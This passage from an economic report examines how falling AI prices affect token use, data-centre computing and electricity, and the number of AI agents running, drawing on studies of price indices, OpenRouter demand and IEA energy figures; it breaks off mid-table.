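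*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found a faster decline. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), a summary, includes an extreme case. In January 2025 a newly released OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

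Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 66% a quarter at first (a factor of 75 a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (a factor of 4.7 a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. For a danger that needs only the capability of a two-year-old model, an annual factor closer to 5 than 13 is therefore more appropriate.

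### The cost of running the best model

The cost of running the best-performing model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new best model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor did. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall.

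Most buyers do not pay for the best model. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, while the best model scored above 0.7. Translation and legal work ran on models costing less than 20 cents per million input tokens, and search-engine optimisation ran on models costing $1.40. For routine work, the relevant price is the price at fixed capability. But a company that moves its coding agents to the newest model at every release may see its cost per task rise.

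The table shows how much the estimated elasticity depends on the choice of price measure. The estimates are for a hypothetical market in which use grew tenfold in a year, and they assume that price explains all of the growth.

| Price | Change per year | Implied elasticity if use grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price per token of the same model | down 7% | more than 30 |
| Posted price per token, adjusted for capability | down 40% | 4.5 |
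| Cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | down 81% | 1.4 |
| Cost of a fixed score on Epoch AI's five benchmarks | down 92% | 0.9 |
| Cost of running the best model | up 3 to 18 times | none, because the price rose |

The same growth in use looks elastic or inelastic depending on the price index, so an elasticity is only usable together with the price series it was estimated from. Applying an elasticity estimated from token prices to Epoch AI's thirteenfold price fall is an easy mistake that produces a large error. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 40% price fall raises use by 75%, while a thirteenfold fall raises it almost 17-fold.

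### Why estimates of the same fall disagree

The 40% in the table comes from an index that Zhu built to correct token prices for quality. It uses a standard method from the economics of computers, called hedonic regression. Zhu first combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability number θ for each model, then fitted the equation

log p = α + βθ + δₜ,

where p is a model's posted price, β is how much more suppliers charge for capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t after allowing for capability. The average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by 7% a year, but those models also became much more capable. Once the regression puts a value on the extra capability, the price falls by 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

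New models account for the entire fall, which came in steps. The largest were in February, May and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

A decline of 40% a year is much smaller than a fall by a factor of 13. One reason for the gap is that Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that are poor value, while Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for each score. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where including models that an earlier one had beaten reduced the yearly price fall on GPQA Diamond from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8. An unweighted average also gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. When Zhu weighted the index by tokens for 56 models with 2025 usage records, the yearly fall increased from a factor of 7 to about 21. The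 group was small and unusual, but the result suggests that prices fell faster for the models people were buying.

The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. Epoch AI's earlier work on token prices found yearly factors from 9 to 900, depending on the performance threshold. Estimates from token prices tend to overstate the decline, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token but use so many more tokens that an answer costs more.

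Both methods also depend on benchmarks, and some benchmark questions have probably leaked into training data. Zhu flagged six benchmarks that had suspicious results and recalculated without them. The ranking of models hardly changed, but in one version of the index the yearly price fall shrank from 59% to 32%. The models on sale still improved by about as much, but the estimate of how much more suppliers charge for extra capability (β) fell by about half, so the same improvement counted for a smaller price fall.

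None of these figures gives the price of a finished piece of work. Zhu tried to estimate this price and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, partly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's figure is closer, since it includes the tokens a model uses on each question, but an exam question needs no retries, integration or human checking. For agent tasks, the thirteenfold yearly fall is best treated as an upper limit on how fast the full cost is falling.

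### How much of the fall is efficiency

Suppliers can lower a price because each answer takes less computing, because hardware has become cheaper, or because they accept a smaller margin. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. At a fixed level of capability, the price of these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on science questions and 4.7 on mathematics. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the price factor by the hardware factor leaves a factor of about 3 for better algorithms, which here include everything from training data to model design.

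Open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices overall on science questions, but much more slowly on mathematics (4.7 against 11.7). The mathematics result suggests that shrinking margins on closed models explain a good part of the overall decline. The intervals are wide, and the science figure was only 1.2 among all open-weight models, including poor value ones. A factor of 3 for algorithms is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

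The causes of a single price cut are hard to separate, as OpenAI's cuts of 30 July 2026 show. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the larger Terra by 20% (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits engineering work by the company's own models, which reduced the cost of serving a model by 20% and raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Even if those gains compound, they lower costs by about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% cut must have come from other savings, a lower margin, or a high launch price.

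Margins don't matter for exposure, because customers respond to a lower price whatever the reason for it, but they do affect the Jevons condition. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 11.7 while the computation needed per answer falls by a factor of only 3.3, as in the mathematics estimates. Total computation then rises if the elasticity is above 0.48, rather than above 1, because use responds to the whole price fall while only the better algorithms reduce the computation per answer.

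### Elasticity among companies selling the same model

The ideal way to estimate an elasticity is to change the price for randomly chosen customers and hold everything else constant. Demirer and colleagues approximated this by comparing companies on OpenRouter, which often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing hosts of the same model holds its quality constant. Each of the 32,539 observations records how many tokens of one model one host sold on one day, along with the host's price, speed and the longest text it accepted.

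The first estimate compares all hosts and models on the same day and gives an elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. The second estimate adds a control for each model, so it compares different prices for the same model, and gives 1.08. A cheap host might still have another advantage, such as reliability, so the last estimate also controls for each pairing of host and model, and for everything that affects a model on a given day. It uses only changes in one host's price relative to other hosts of the same model, and gives 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

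This is the elasticity for one host, and the elasticity for AI as a whole must be lower. When one host cuts its price, customers move to it from other hosts. If every host cuts its price equally, nobody has a reason to move, and only new use remains. Suppose all hosts are alike, e is the elasticity for a single host, and d is the share of its extra tokens that it takes from others. The elasticity for the whole market is then

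e × (1 − d).

With e at 1.11, the response excluding tokens that moved from other hosts is 0.56 if half the extra tokens moved and 0.22 if 80% did. Demirer and colleagues do not estimate this share, d. It is probably high, since the hosts sell an identical product and a customer can switch by changing a setting. Often the customer does not choose the host, because OpenRouter's software picks one by default, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers.

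Another reason for caution about the 1.11 figure is that controlling for everything that affects a model on a given day also removes any change in that model's total use. The figure reflects only how customers divide a model's tokens among its hosts, so it is not direct evidence of whether cheaper AI makes them buy more tokens overall.

Other evidence in the paper suggests that many buyers are not very sensitive to price. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of tokens at the end of 2025. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality, but if buyers cared mainly about price, more of them would have switched to open-weight models.

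Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open, because a company may take months to decide whether to build AI into a product, and is more likely to change its plans after two years of falling prices than after a price change that lasts a week. Their data covers only day-to-day changes among open-weight models, so it can't show how businesses respond to the steady price decline that matters most for a forecast.

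### OpenAI's discounts of summer 2026

A larger test came when OpenAI offered big discounts on Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August 2026 and left its top model, Sol, at list price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use on the marketplace rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol rose 1.1-fold, which gives a rough idea of how much use would have grown without a discount.

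Use of a single model again responded more to price than use across the market did. If Luna's customers paid 80% less, its 13.8-fold growth implies an elasticity of 1.6, and if they paid 90% less, 1.1. These elasticities apply only to Luna, which was competing with dozens of similar models.

OpenRouter reports that most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models rather than OpenAI's own. This could reflect customers switching to Luna or new use of Luna. Because shares always add up to 100%, extra requests to Luna would lower every competitor's share even if none of them lost a customer. Telling switching from new use would require comparing competitors' token counts with their earlier trend or following individual customers.

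Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it after the discount ended. Even so, total daily token use of the two models was higher after the discounts than during them, which OpenRouter attributes mostly to a few very large customers. This concentration matters for estimating exposure because one large customer running an automated service creates different risks from thousands of small ones.

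The permanent price cuts of 30 July make it harder to interpret use after the promotion. They took effect three days into the promotion, so when the discounts ended Luna still cost 80% less than it had before the cut. Continued use may reflect that lower price. Both models were also new, and use of a successful new model tends to grow regardless of price. The episode shows that buyers react to a large price cut within days, but it does not give an elasticity for AI use as a whole.

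### Price response and demand shift on OpenRouter

The most quoted figures for 2026 follow all paid use of OpenRouter. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, EconoTimes reports, tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, a factor of 5.8. Attributing all the growth to price gives a naive elasticity of

ln 44 / ln 5.8 ≈ 2.2.

Taken at face value, halving the price of AI would more than quadruple its use. The calculation assumes that use would not have grown at all at January's prices. To relax that assumption, let g be the factor by which use would have grown at an unchanged price (the demand shift), k the factor by which the price fell and e the true elasticity. Use then grows by g × k^e, and the naive formula gives

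e + ln g / ln k.

The second term is error and can be larger than the elasticity. The table shows the true elasticity for different sizes of the demand shift.

| Growth in tokens at unchanged prices | True elasticity |
|---|---|
| none | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 7.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.4 |
| 44-fold | 0 |

In the middle row, elasticity is 1, so a price cut leaves spending unchanged and any growth in spending must come from the demand shift. Demand on OpenRouter was elastic in 2026 only if token use would have grown less than 7.6-fold had prices stayed at January's level.

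Growth of that size in ten months would be extraordinary for most products, but it is conceivable here. During 2025, token use on OpenRouter grew enormously while the average price paid hardly changed. Better models make new tasks possible, and agents use many more tokens per task than people do. Some of the growth may also be existing use that moved to OpenRouter. The series excludes subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, and requests billed to customers' own accounts with those companies. A firm that switches from buying directly from OpenAI to buying through OpenRouter therefore appears as new use, even if its total use has not changed.

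The average price per token is also a problem because it can fall when no supplier has cut a price. Suppliers typically charge about a tenth of the normal rate for text they have already stored. A request of 10,000 new tokens at $1 per million costs 1 cent. If the customer switches to an agent that also rereads 90,000 stored tokens at 10 cents per million, tokens rise tenfold, the bill rises to 1.9 cents and the average price per token falls by 81%. The naive formula gives an elasticity of 1.4, although no price has changed. A customer who moves from an expensive model to a cheap one also lowers the average.

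### The fall in measured elasticity

OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. Buyers may have become less responsive to lower prices, but the measure could also have dropped with no change in their behavior, because the error term in the formula above shrinks when prices fall faster.

In a hypothetical marketplace, use would grow by 60% a quarter at unchanged prices, and the true elasticity is always 0.5. The naive formula gives an elasticity of 5.5 in a quarter when the price falls by 9%, but 1.2 in a quarter when it falls by 49%. The formula attributes all growth in use to the price change, so unrelated growth inflates the estimate more when the price change is small.

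OpenRouter's figures fit this pattern. Use and spending moved closely together early in the year, so the average price was falling slowly, and it fell steeply only later. Between October and November, tokens rose by 79% and the average price fell by 39%, which gives a naive elasticity of 1.2 for that month alone. The high elasticity in the second quarter is therefore poor evidence of a strong Jevons effect, and its later decline is poor evidence that the effect has ended.

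The low estimates are more informative, because a demand shift normally pushes the naive estimate up. In the four weeks to mid-November, tokens grew by 39% while spending was flat, so the naive elasticity was about 1. If a small part of that growth would have happened without the price cut, the true elasticity was below 1. This inference could be wrong because some customers will take longer than four weeks to respond to a price cut, and because changes in the mix of models and stored tokens affect the average price here too.

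### Evidence from business spending

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young companies, so figures from other sources are useful. Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, publishes a token price index based on what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that this index peaked at $1.22 per million tokens in late February 2026 and had fallen 48% by October. Silicon Data's index, which covers more suppliers, fell 54% from its peak in late May.

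Phillips cites several causes besides price cuts, including a move to cheaper open-weight models and the growing share of stored tokens in long agent sessions. The move to open-weight models can explain some of the decline in Silicon Data's figures, but it cannot directly explain the decline in Ramp's index, which covers only two companies that mainly sell closed models. The remaining explanations for Ramp's decline are list-price cuts, a move to those companies' smaller models, and the growing share of stored tokens.

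Ramp's customers spent about the same on tokens in August and September while using more of them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said it was the first time the company had seen this. As with OpenRouter's November figures, rising use with flat spending implies a naive elasticity of about 1 and a true elasticity that is probably lower. The two sources cover different groups of buyers and give similar estimates for the second half of 2026, but their agreement is less convincing because both measure price as spending divided by tokens.

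Ramp's spending panel also has an advantage over a single marketplace because it shows both sides of the move when a business switches AI suppliers. On a single marketplace, much of that switching would look like growth. Kharazian says billions of dollars can shift between suppliers within a month of a new release.

### Separating the two in practice

Better data could narrow the range considerably. A supplier could offer a discount to a random sample of customers and compare their total use of AI, including what they buy from competitors, with other customers' total use. OpenAI's discounts could have served this purpose if OpenAI had withheld them from half its customers. Without an experiment, a researcher could compare customers who relied heavily on Luna before its price fell with similar customers who did not. In either case, counting completed tasks would be better than counting tokens.

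Releases of new models offer weaker evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from the same month, seems to have added to total use without displacing other popular models. This is consistent with low prices bringing in new work and better models mostly taking over existing work. However, Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days either side of each release, and overall token growth on OpenRouter did not clearly change when most major models arrived. The steady growth between releases was much larger than the effect of any single release.

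Until someone runs a better test, a range of 0.2 to 1.1 seems reasonable for the short-run elasticity of total AI use with respect to price. The top of the range applies only if none of the added use at a host that cuts its price comes from customers switching from elsewhere. That is very unlikely, so values around 0.5 deserve more weight than values around 1. The long-run elasticity could be higher, but nobody has measured it.

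Even the low end of the elasticity range implies a large increase in use, because prices have fallen so much. If the price at fixed capability drops by a factor of 5.3 in a year, as on GPQA Diamond, use rises by 40% at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 130% at 0.5. With Epoch AI's factor of 13, the increases are 67% and 260%. The true figures will be smaller wherever staff time and checking make up most of the cost of a task. These estimates exclude the demand shift, which may well have caused most of the growth in use in 2026.

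## Estimating the effect on computing capacity and electricity

People use AI more when it gets cheaper, but this doesn't necessarily increase the total computing or electricity it needs. Demand elasticities of around 0.5 seem most plausible, and at that level efficiency gains alone would probably reduce the computing AI needs. Yet the world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and technology companies are building more of them at record speed. Better models, tasks that need more computing, training and building for expected demand probably explain most of that growth.

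### Why tokens are a poor measure of computing

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter it uses, so a token from a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 20 times as much computing as one from a model that uses 5 billion. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for any one prompt, a design called mixture of experts. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, say this design cuts computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

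Tokens also differ in how much computing they need within a single model. When a model reads a text, it calculates intermediate results for each token, and the supplier can store these so that the model need not recalculate them when an agent sends the same text again. The average agent request on OpenRouter has about 25 times as many tokens as a person's. If the supplier has already stored the results for 90% of those tokens, and a stored token takes a tenth of the computing of a new one (roughly the ratio of their prices), the agent's request needs less than five times as much computing as the person's. However, the stored results take up memory, which has become scarce.

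### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

An accounting identity connects use to electricity:

electricity = uses × computing per use × energy per computation.

Better algorithms reduce the second factor. Better chips, fewer idle machines and less cooling reduce the third. Cheaper use raises the first.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the median text prompt in the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. AI chips account for 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, other processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead for about 0.02 each. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, gives 0.10 watt-hours. Published estimates for similar prompts differ by a factor of ten, partly because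 of such choices about what to count.

Over roughly the same period, the electricity used by Google's data centres rose 38.4%, reaching 42 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). If the data centres had only answered median prompts, the number of prompts would have had to rise about 46-fold (33 × 1.384), which would look like a very large Jevons effect.

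The calculation fails because text prompts are a small part of what Google's data centres do. Ten billion median prompts a day would use 0.9 TWh a year, or 2% of Google's 43.6 TWh total. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the increase in data-centre electricity use at 11.8 TWh. Using that much on prompts alone would take another 135 billion median prompts a day, about 16 for every person on Earth. The rest of the electricity goes to training, video, search, cloud customers and Google's other operations, which the per-prompt figure excludes.

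The median is also the wrong average for estimating total electricity use, which depends on the mean. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts distort the mean, which is sensible for describing a typical user. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If one request in 100 takes a thousand times the median and the rest take about the median, the mean is 11 times the median. If there were ten times as many heavy requests, the median would stay the same. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* cautions that the figure compares two points in time and will change with new models and user behaviour.

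Google's emissions also rose in total while falling per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues found that emissions from making the hardware fell 36-fold per prompt. But Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25% in 2025, according to its chief sustainability officer in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). Its total emissions rose by 18%, mainly because of hardware manufacturing, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

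Brandt also estimates that Google's carbon footprint would have been five times as large without efficiency gains and clean energy. If that scenario keeps the amount of computing at its actual level, it assumes no rebound. Less efficient machines would have raised Google's costs, and Google would probably have run less computing, so the true saving would be smaller than the estimate.

### Data-centre electricity since 2010

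In the 2010s, gains in data-centre efficiency nearly kept up with demand. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the work done by the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 84%.

The data from this period are compatible with almost any rebound, though people often cite them as evidence against the Jevons paradox. If the work would have grown 6.5-fold without the efficiency gains, there was no rebound, and the gains saved 84% of the electricity the work would otherwise have used. If the work grew only because computing became cheaper, the rebound was slightly over 100%, and the gains saved no electricity.

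The flat period then ended. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, reproduce an IEA series in which growth speeds up in 2017, to about 12% a year. They attribute this to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. The turn came five years before ChatGPT, so cheap chatbots can't have started it. (The IEA series and Masanet and colleagues' estimates overlap in 2017 and 2018 and disagree somewhat about when growth resumed.)

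The IEA's figures since then are:

| Year | Data-centre electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | IEA estimate, about 1.5% of world electricity use |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | IEA estimate |
| 2030 | 950 TWh | central projection from earlier in 2026, about 3% of world demand |
| 2030 | roughly 1,000 TWh | projection of November 2026, under current policies |

The last figure comes from Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Both projections imply growth of 14–16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

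Operators achieved some of the earlier savings by moving work into buildings that use less electricity for cooling and power conversion, but this source of savings is running out. Brandt puts this overhead at 54% of computing energy across the industry and 9% at Google. A company that moves its servers from an average building to one like Google's saves 29% of the electricity they use, but Google could save only 8% by eliminating its remaining overhead.

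AI's electricity use has grown despite faster efficiency gains. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, against about 20% a year for general computing in the 2010s. Data centres that specialise in AI still used 50% more electricity in 2025. These figures imply that they did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. Major AI suppliers reported three times as many active users, which leaves a factor of five to be explained by more tasks per user, heavier tasks and training. Simple questions contribute little. The IEA calculates that AI would use less than 4 TWh a year if it answered every conventional internet search with a short text.

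### How much of the growth comes from efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues' results for science questions roughly show the effect of efficiency alone. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, and better algorithms reduced the computing per answer by a factor of about 3. Total computing therefore changes by a factor of (5.3^e)/3, where e is the price elasticity.

At an elasticity of 0.2, total computing falls by 53%. At 0.5 it falls by 23%, and at 1.1 it more than doubles. The break-even elasticity is 0.66. The plausible short-run range includes values above and below this threshold, but the more likely values are below it.

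At the central elasticity of 0.5, causes other than cheaper answers would have had to nearly double AI's electricity use to produce the 50% rise in 2025, and to increase it even more if chips also became more efficient. This suggests that demand shifts and training caused most of the growth, but the argument is not strong because the factor of 3 is very uncertain and long-run elasticities may be higher.

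### When chips are scarce

The estimate above assumes that suppliers can run as much or as little computing as customers want. When every chip is already busy, an efficiency gain can't increase the amount of computing because there are no spare chips, and it doesn't have to reduce it because other work fills the freed time. Instead, the same chips handle more uses, twice as many if efficiency doubles.

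Suppliers may have to cut prices to find customers for the extra output. With a constant elasticity e and an efficiency gain of k, the price per use changes by a factor of k^(−1/e). Each chip now handles k times as many uses, so what it earns in an hour (its rent) changes by a factor of

k × k^(−1/e) = k^(1−1/e).

Rents rise only if the elasticity is above 1, which is the same as the Jevons condition. The table shows the effects of doubling efficiency. In the last column, companies have had time to build or retire chips until rents return to their old level.

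| Elasticity | Uses, capacity fixed | Price per use, capacity fixed | Chip rent, capacity fixed | Total computing in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +100% | −75% | −50% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | −50% | no change | no change |
| 1.3 | +100% | −41% | +17% | +23% |

So an efficiency gain raises the return on building more capacity if demand is elastic and lowers it if demand is inelastic.

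The second column matters most for total harm. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises use by 41% when chips are freely available and by 100% when they are scarce and fully occupied. Scarcity therefore makes use respond more to an efficiency gain, although it holds down the level of use. This effect is limited because owners will switch chips off if the rent no longer covers electricity and other running costs.

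A real shortage can also leave customers queuing at the posted price. Capacity freed by an efficiency gain then goes to those waiting, so use rises, but neither prices nor rents have to fall until the queue is gone. Any estimate that starts from prices will miss this increase in use.

### Memory and capital spending in 2026

The IEA describes a scramble in 2026 for chips, manufacturing capacity, grid connections and electricity, and expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory capacity, and expects shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14% in 2026 (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). When supply can't expand quickly, some of the memory that goes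 to AI would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

Investment is rising fast in response. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Satellite images show that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make very fast growth in electricity use less likely in the next few years, but that investment in removing them could push electricity use above its central projection after 2030.

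This boom does not prove that efficiency raises demand for computing, because companies build for the demand they expect several years ahead, and they may be wrong. The IEA notes that the investment has outgrown what the companies can fund themselves, so it depends on investor sentiment in capital markets. Some of the capacity is also for developing models rather than running them, and a fall in the price of answers affects that part only indirectly. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook in which experiments and training took 30% of the power used for machine learning.

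Dollar figures can also overstate growth in computing capacity, because a memory shortage raises the cost of a data centre without adding chips. Nvidia's revenue is similarly ambiguous, since it can grow because customers buy more chips or because each chip costs more.

The hourly price of renting a particular chip would be better evidence. If it rose in the weeks after an unexpected efficiency gain, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1, that would suggest elastic demand. A researcher would still have to rule out better models as the cause, since they can raise rents however elastic demand is.

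### Energy use outside data centres

AI also changes how much energy offices, factories and lorries use. He and colleagues' estimates for the United States, which include savings in commercial buildings and larger increases in industry and transport, rest on a simple equation. Leaving out entirely new activities, the change in a sector's energy use is

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1],

where E is the energy used in work that AI could affect, α is the share of that work that adopts AI, η is the energy saved per unit of output, and ε is the growth in output that lower costs bring about. If AI saves 20% per unit, energy use rises once output grows by more than 25%.

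He and colleagues estimate that full adoption would increase total energy use by 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) a year, with a 90% range from 0.52 to 4.12. A stricter conversion of the older rebound studies into output growth halves the central estimate. Adoption is also far from full, since AI is currently used in work that accounts for about 1.4 quadrillion Btu, compared with 12.1 quadrillion for all the work it could affect.

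Energy use rises in over 99% of the simulations for industry and transport, and falls in 88% of those for commercial buildings. These percentages mostly reflect how differently He and colleagues assumed demand would respond in each sector. On their scale, energy use rises if a sector's demand response exceeds about 0.8, and they assumed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. They acknowledge that the percentages describe their parameter ranges and are not probabilities.

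Worldwide estimates are less one-sided. The IEA calculates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them, while AI-driven economic growth could raise energy demand by 1–4%. AI could therefore increase or reduce energy use outside data centres. Falling AI prices affect the result mainly by speeding up adoption, but the price of tokens is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most factories and freight companies.

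### How many AI systems can run at once

Computing capacity matters for risk even where electricity is clean and plentiful, because it limits how many AI systems can run at once. The maximum is the available computing divided by the computing each system needs. Rottenberg and colleagues put the consumption of a typical large data centre at 100 megawatts. If each running agent needed 500 watts, such a centre could run 200,000 agents at once. Halving the computing per agent would raise the number to 400,000 without new chips or more electricity.

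The number of copies of a model running at once affects harm differently from the number of tasks they do in a year. If an unusual input triggers a flaw in the model, 400,000 copies can fail in the same hour, before anyone has corrected the first mistake. If the same tasks were spread over a year, people would have time to notice the flaw and fix it. A large stock of chips also lets whoever controls it start many agents quickly.

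Part of this capacity is normally used for other work. Facebook's 2022 breakdown implies that moving all the computing used for experiments and training to running models would increase the capacity for running them by 43%. A company that has just finished a large training run can make this switch within days if the hardware suits both jobs.

Low elasticity of demand gives little protection, because chips last for years and their owners have a strong incentive to keep them busy. If demand is inelastic, chip rents fall and companies build less capacity, but existing chips can still run more agents after each efficiency gain. The IEA uses satellites to track data centre construction, but satellites can't detect a new algorithm that doubles the number of agents running inside.

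## Estimating the effect on the number and reach of AI agents

The number of AI agents is growing more slowly than the number of tokens they use. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. By a rough calculation, falling prices explain between a fifth and a half of that rise. Better models, easier-to-use products and changes inside firms probably explain the rest. Users are also giving agents longer tasks and more tools, so counting agents alone would understate the growth in risk exposure.

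### What a rise in tokens can mean

A token total is the product of four quantities:

tokens = users × tasks per user × steps per task × tokens per step.

A step here is one call to the model, usually followed by an action such as running a command or opening a file. Suppose a company has 100 users who each delegate 20 tasks a month, and each task takes five steps of 2,000 tokens. The table shows four ways the company's monthly token use could grow tenfold.

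| Source of growth | Users | Tasks | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting month) | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Ten times as many users | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200 million |
| Ten times as many tasks per user | 100 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200 million |
| Ten times as many steps per task | 100 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 200 million |
| Ten times as many tokens per step | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 million |

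If a company's token use grows tenfold because it has more users or more tasks per user, ten times as many tasks can go wrong. If the growth comes from more steps per task, the company delegates no extra work, but its agents take ten times as many actions. If it comes from more tokens per step, the agents only read longer documents.

Longer tasks usually use more tokens per step too. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, a task of n steps takes 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Ten steps take 55,000 tokens and 100 steps take about 5 million, so ten times as many steps use about 92 times as many tokens.

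*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 68-fold rise in OpenRouter's weekly tokens between December 2024 and March 2026 largely to the spread of agents that work in such loops. At OpenRouter's averages for October 2026, a marketplace that went from no agent requests to 21% would handle six times as many tokens, even with the same total number of requests.

Token growth can also understate the growth in deployments, because better models need fewer attempts and developers find ways to send them less text. If tokens triple while tokens per task halve, the number of tasks rises sixfold.

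So far the heaviest users differ from others mainly in how much work they get out of each request. Tokenfeed reports that in OpenAI's data on business customers, firms at the 95th percentile of usage consume 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, and the number of messages explains only 36% of the gap.

### Counts of agents, running time and tools

Even AI suppliers don't know how many agents are running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent. The available figures are counts of people, projects and hours instead.

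OpenAI's usage records give the best count of people using agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of active personal-account holders used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, compared with 17.3% of users at business customers and close to 100% at OpenAI itself. Codex accounted for 16.5% of output tokens on personal accounts and 63.3% on business ones. A business user of Codex therefore generates about ten times as many tokens with it as the average business user does with ChatGPT. Using token share to measure adoption among business users would overstate it almost fourfold.

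The table adds results from Anthropic's study, a later Anthropic report on its coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes OpenAI's own researchers. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a workflow.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of Codex | January 2026 | over 5 times as many by June | Johnston and colleagues |
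| Share of GitHub software projects with coding-agent activity | late 2025 | more than doubled in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Personal Codex users who delegated a task worth 8 hours of human work | 2.1% (December 2025) | 25.6% (May 2026) | Johnston and colleagues |
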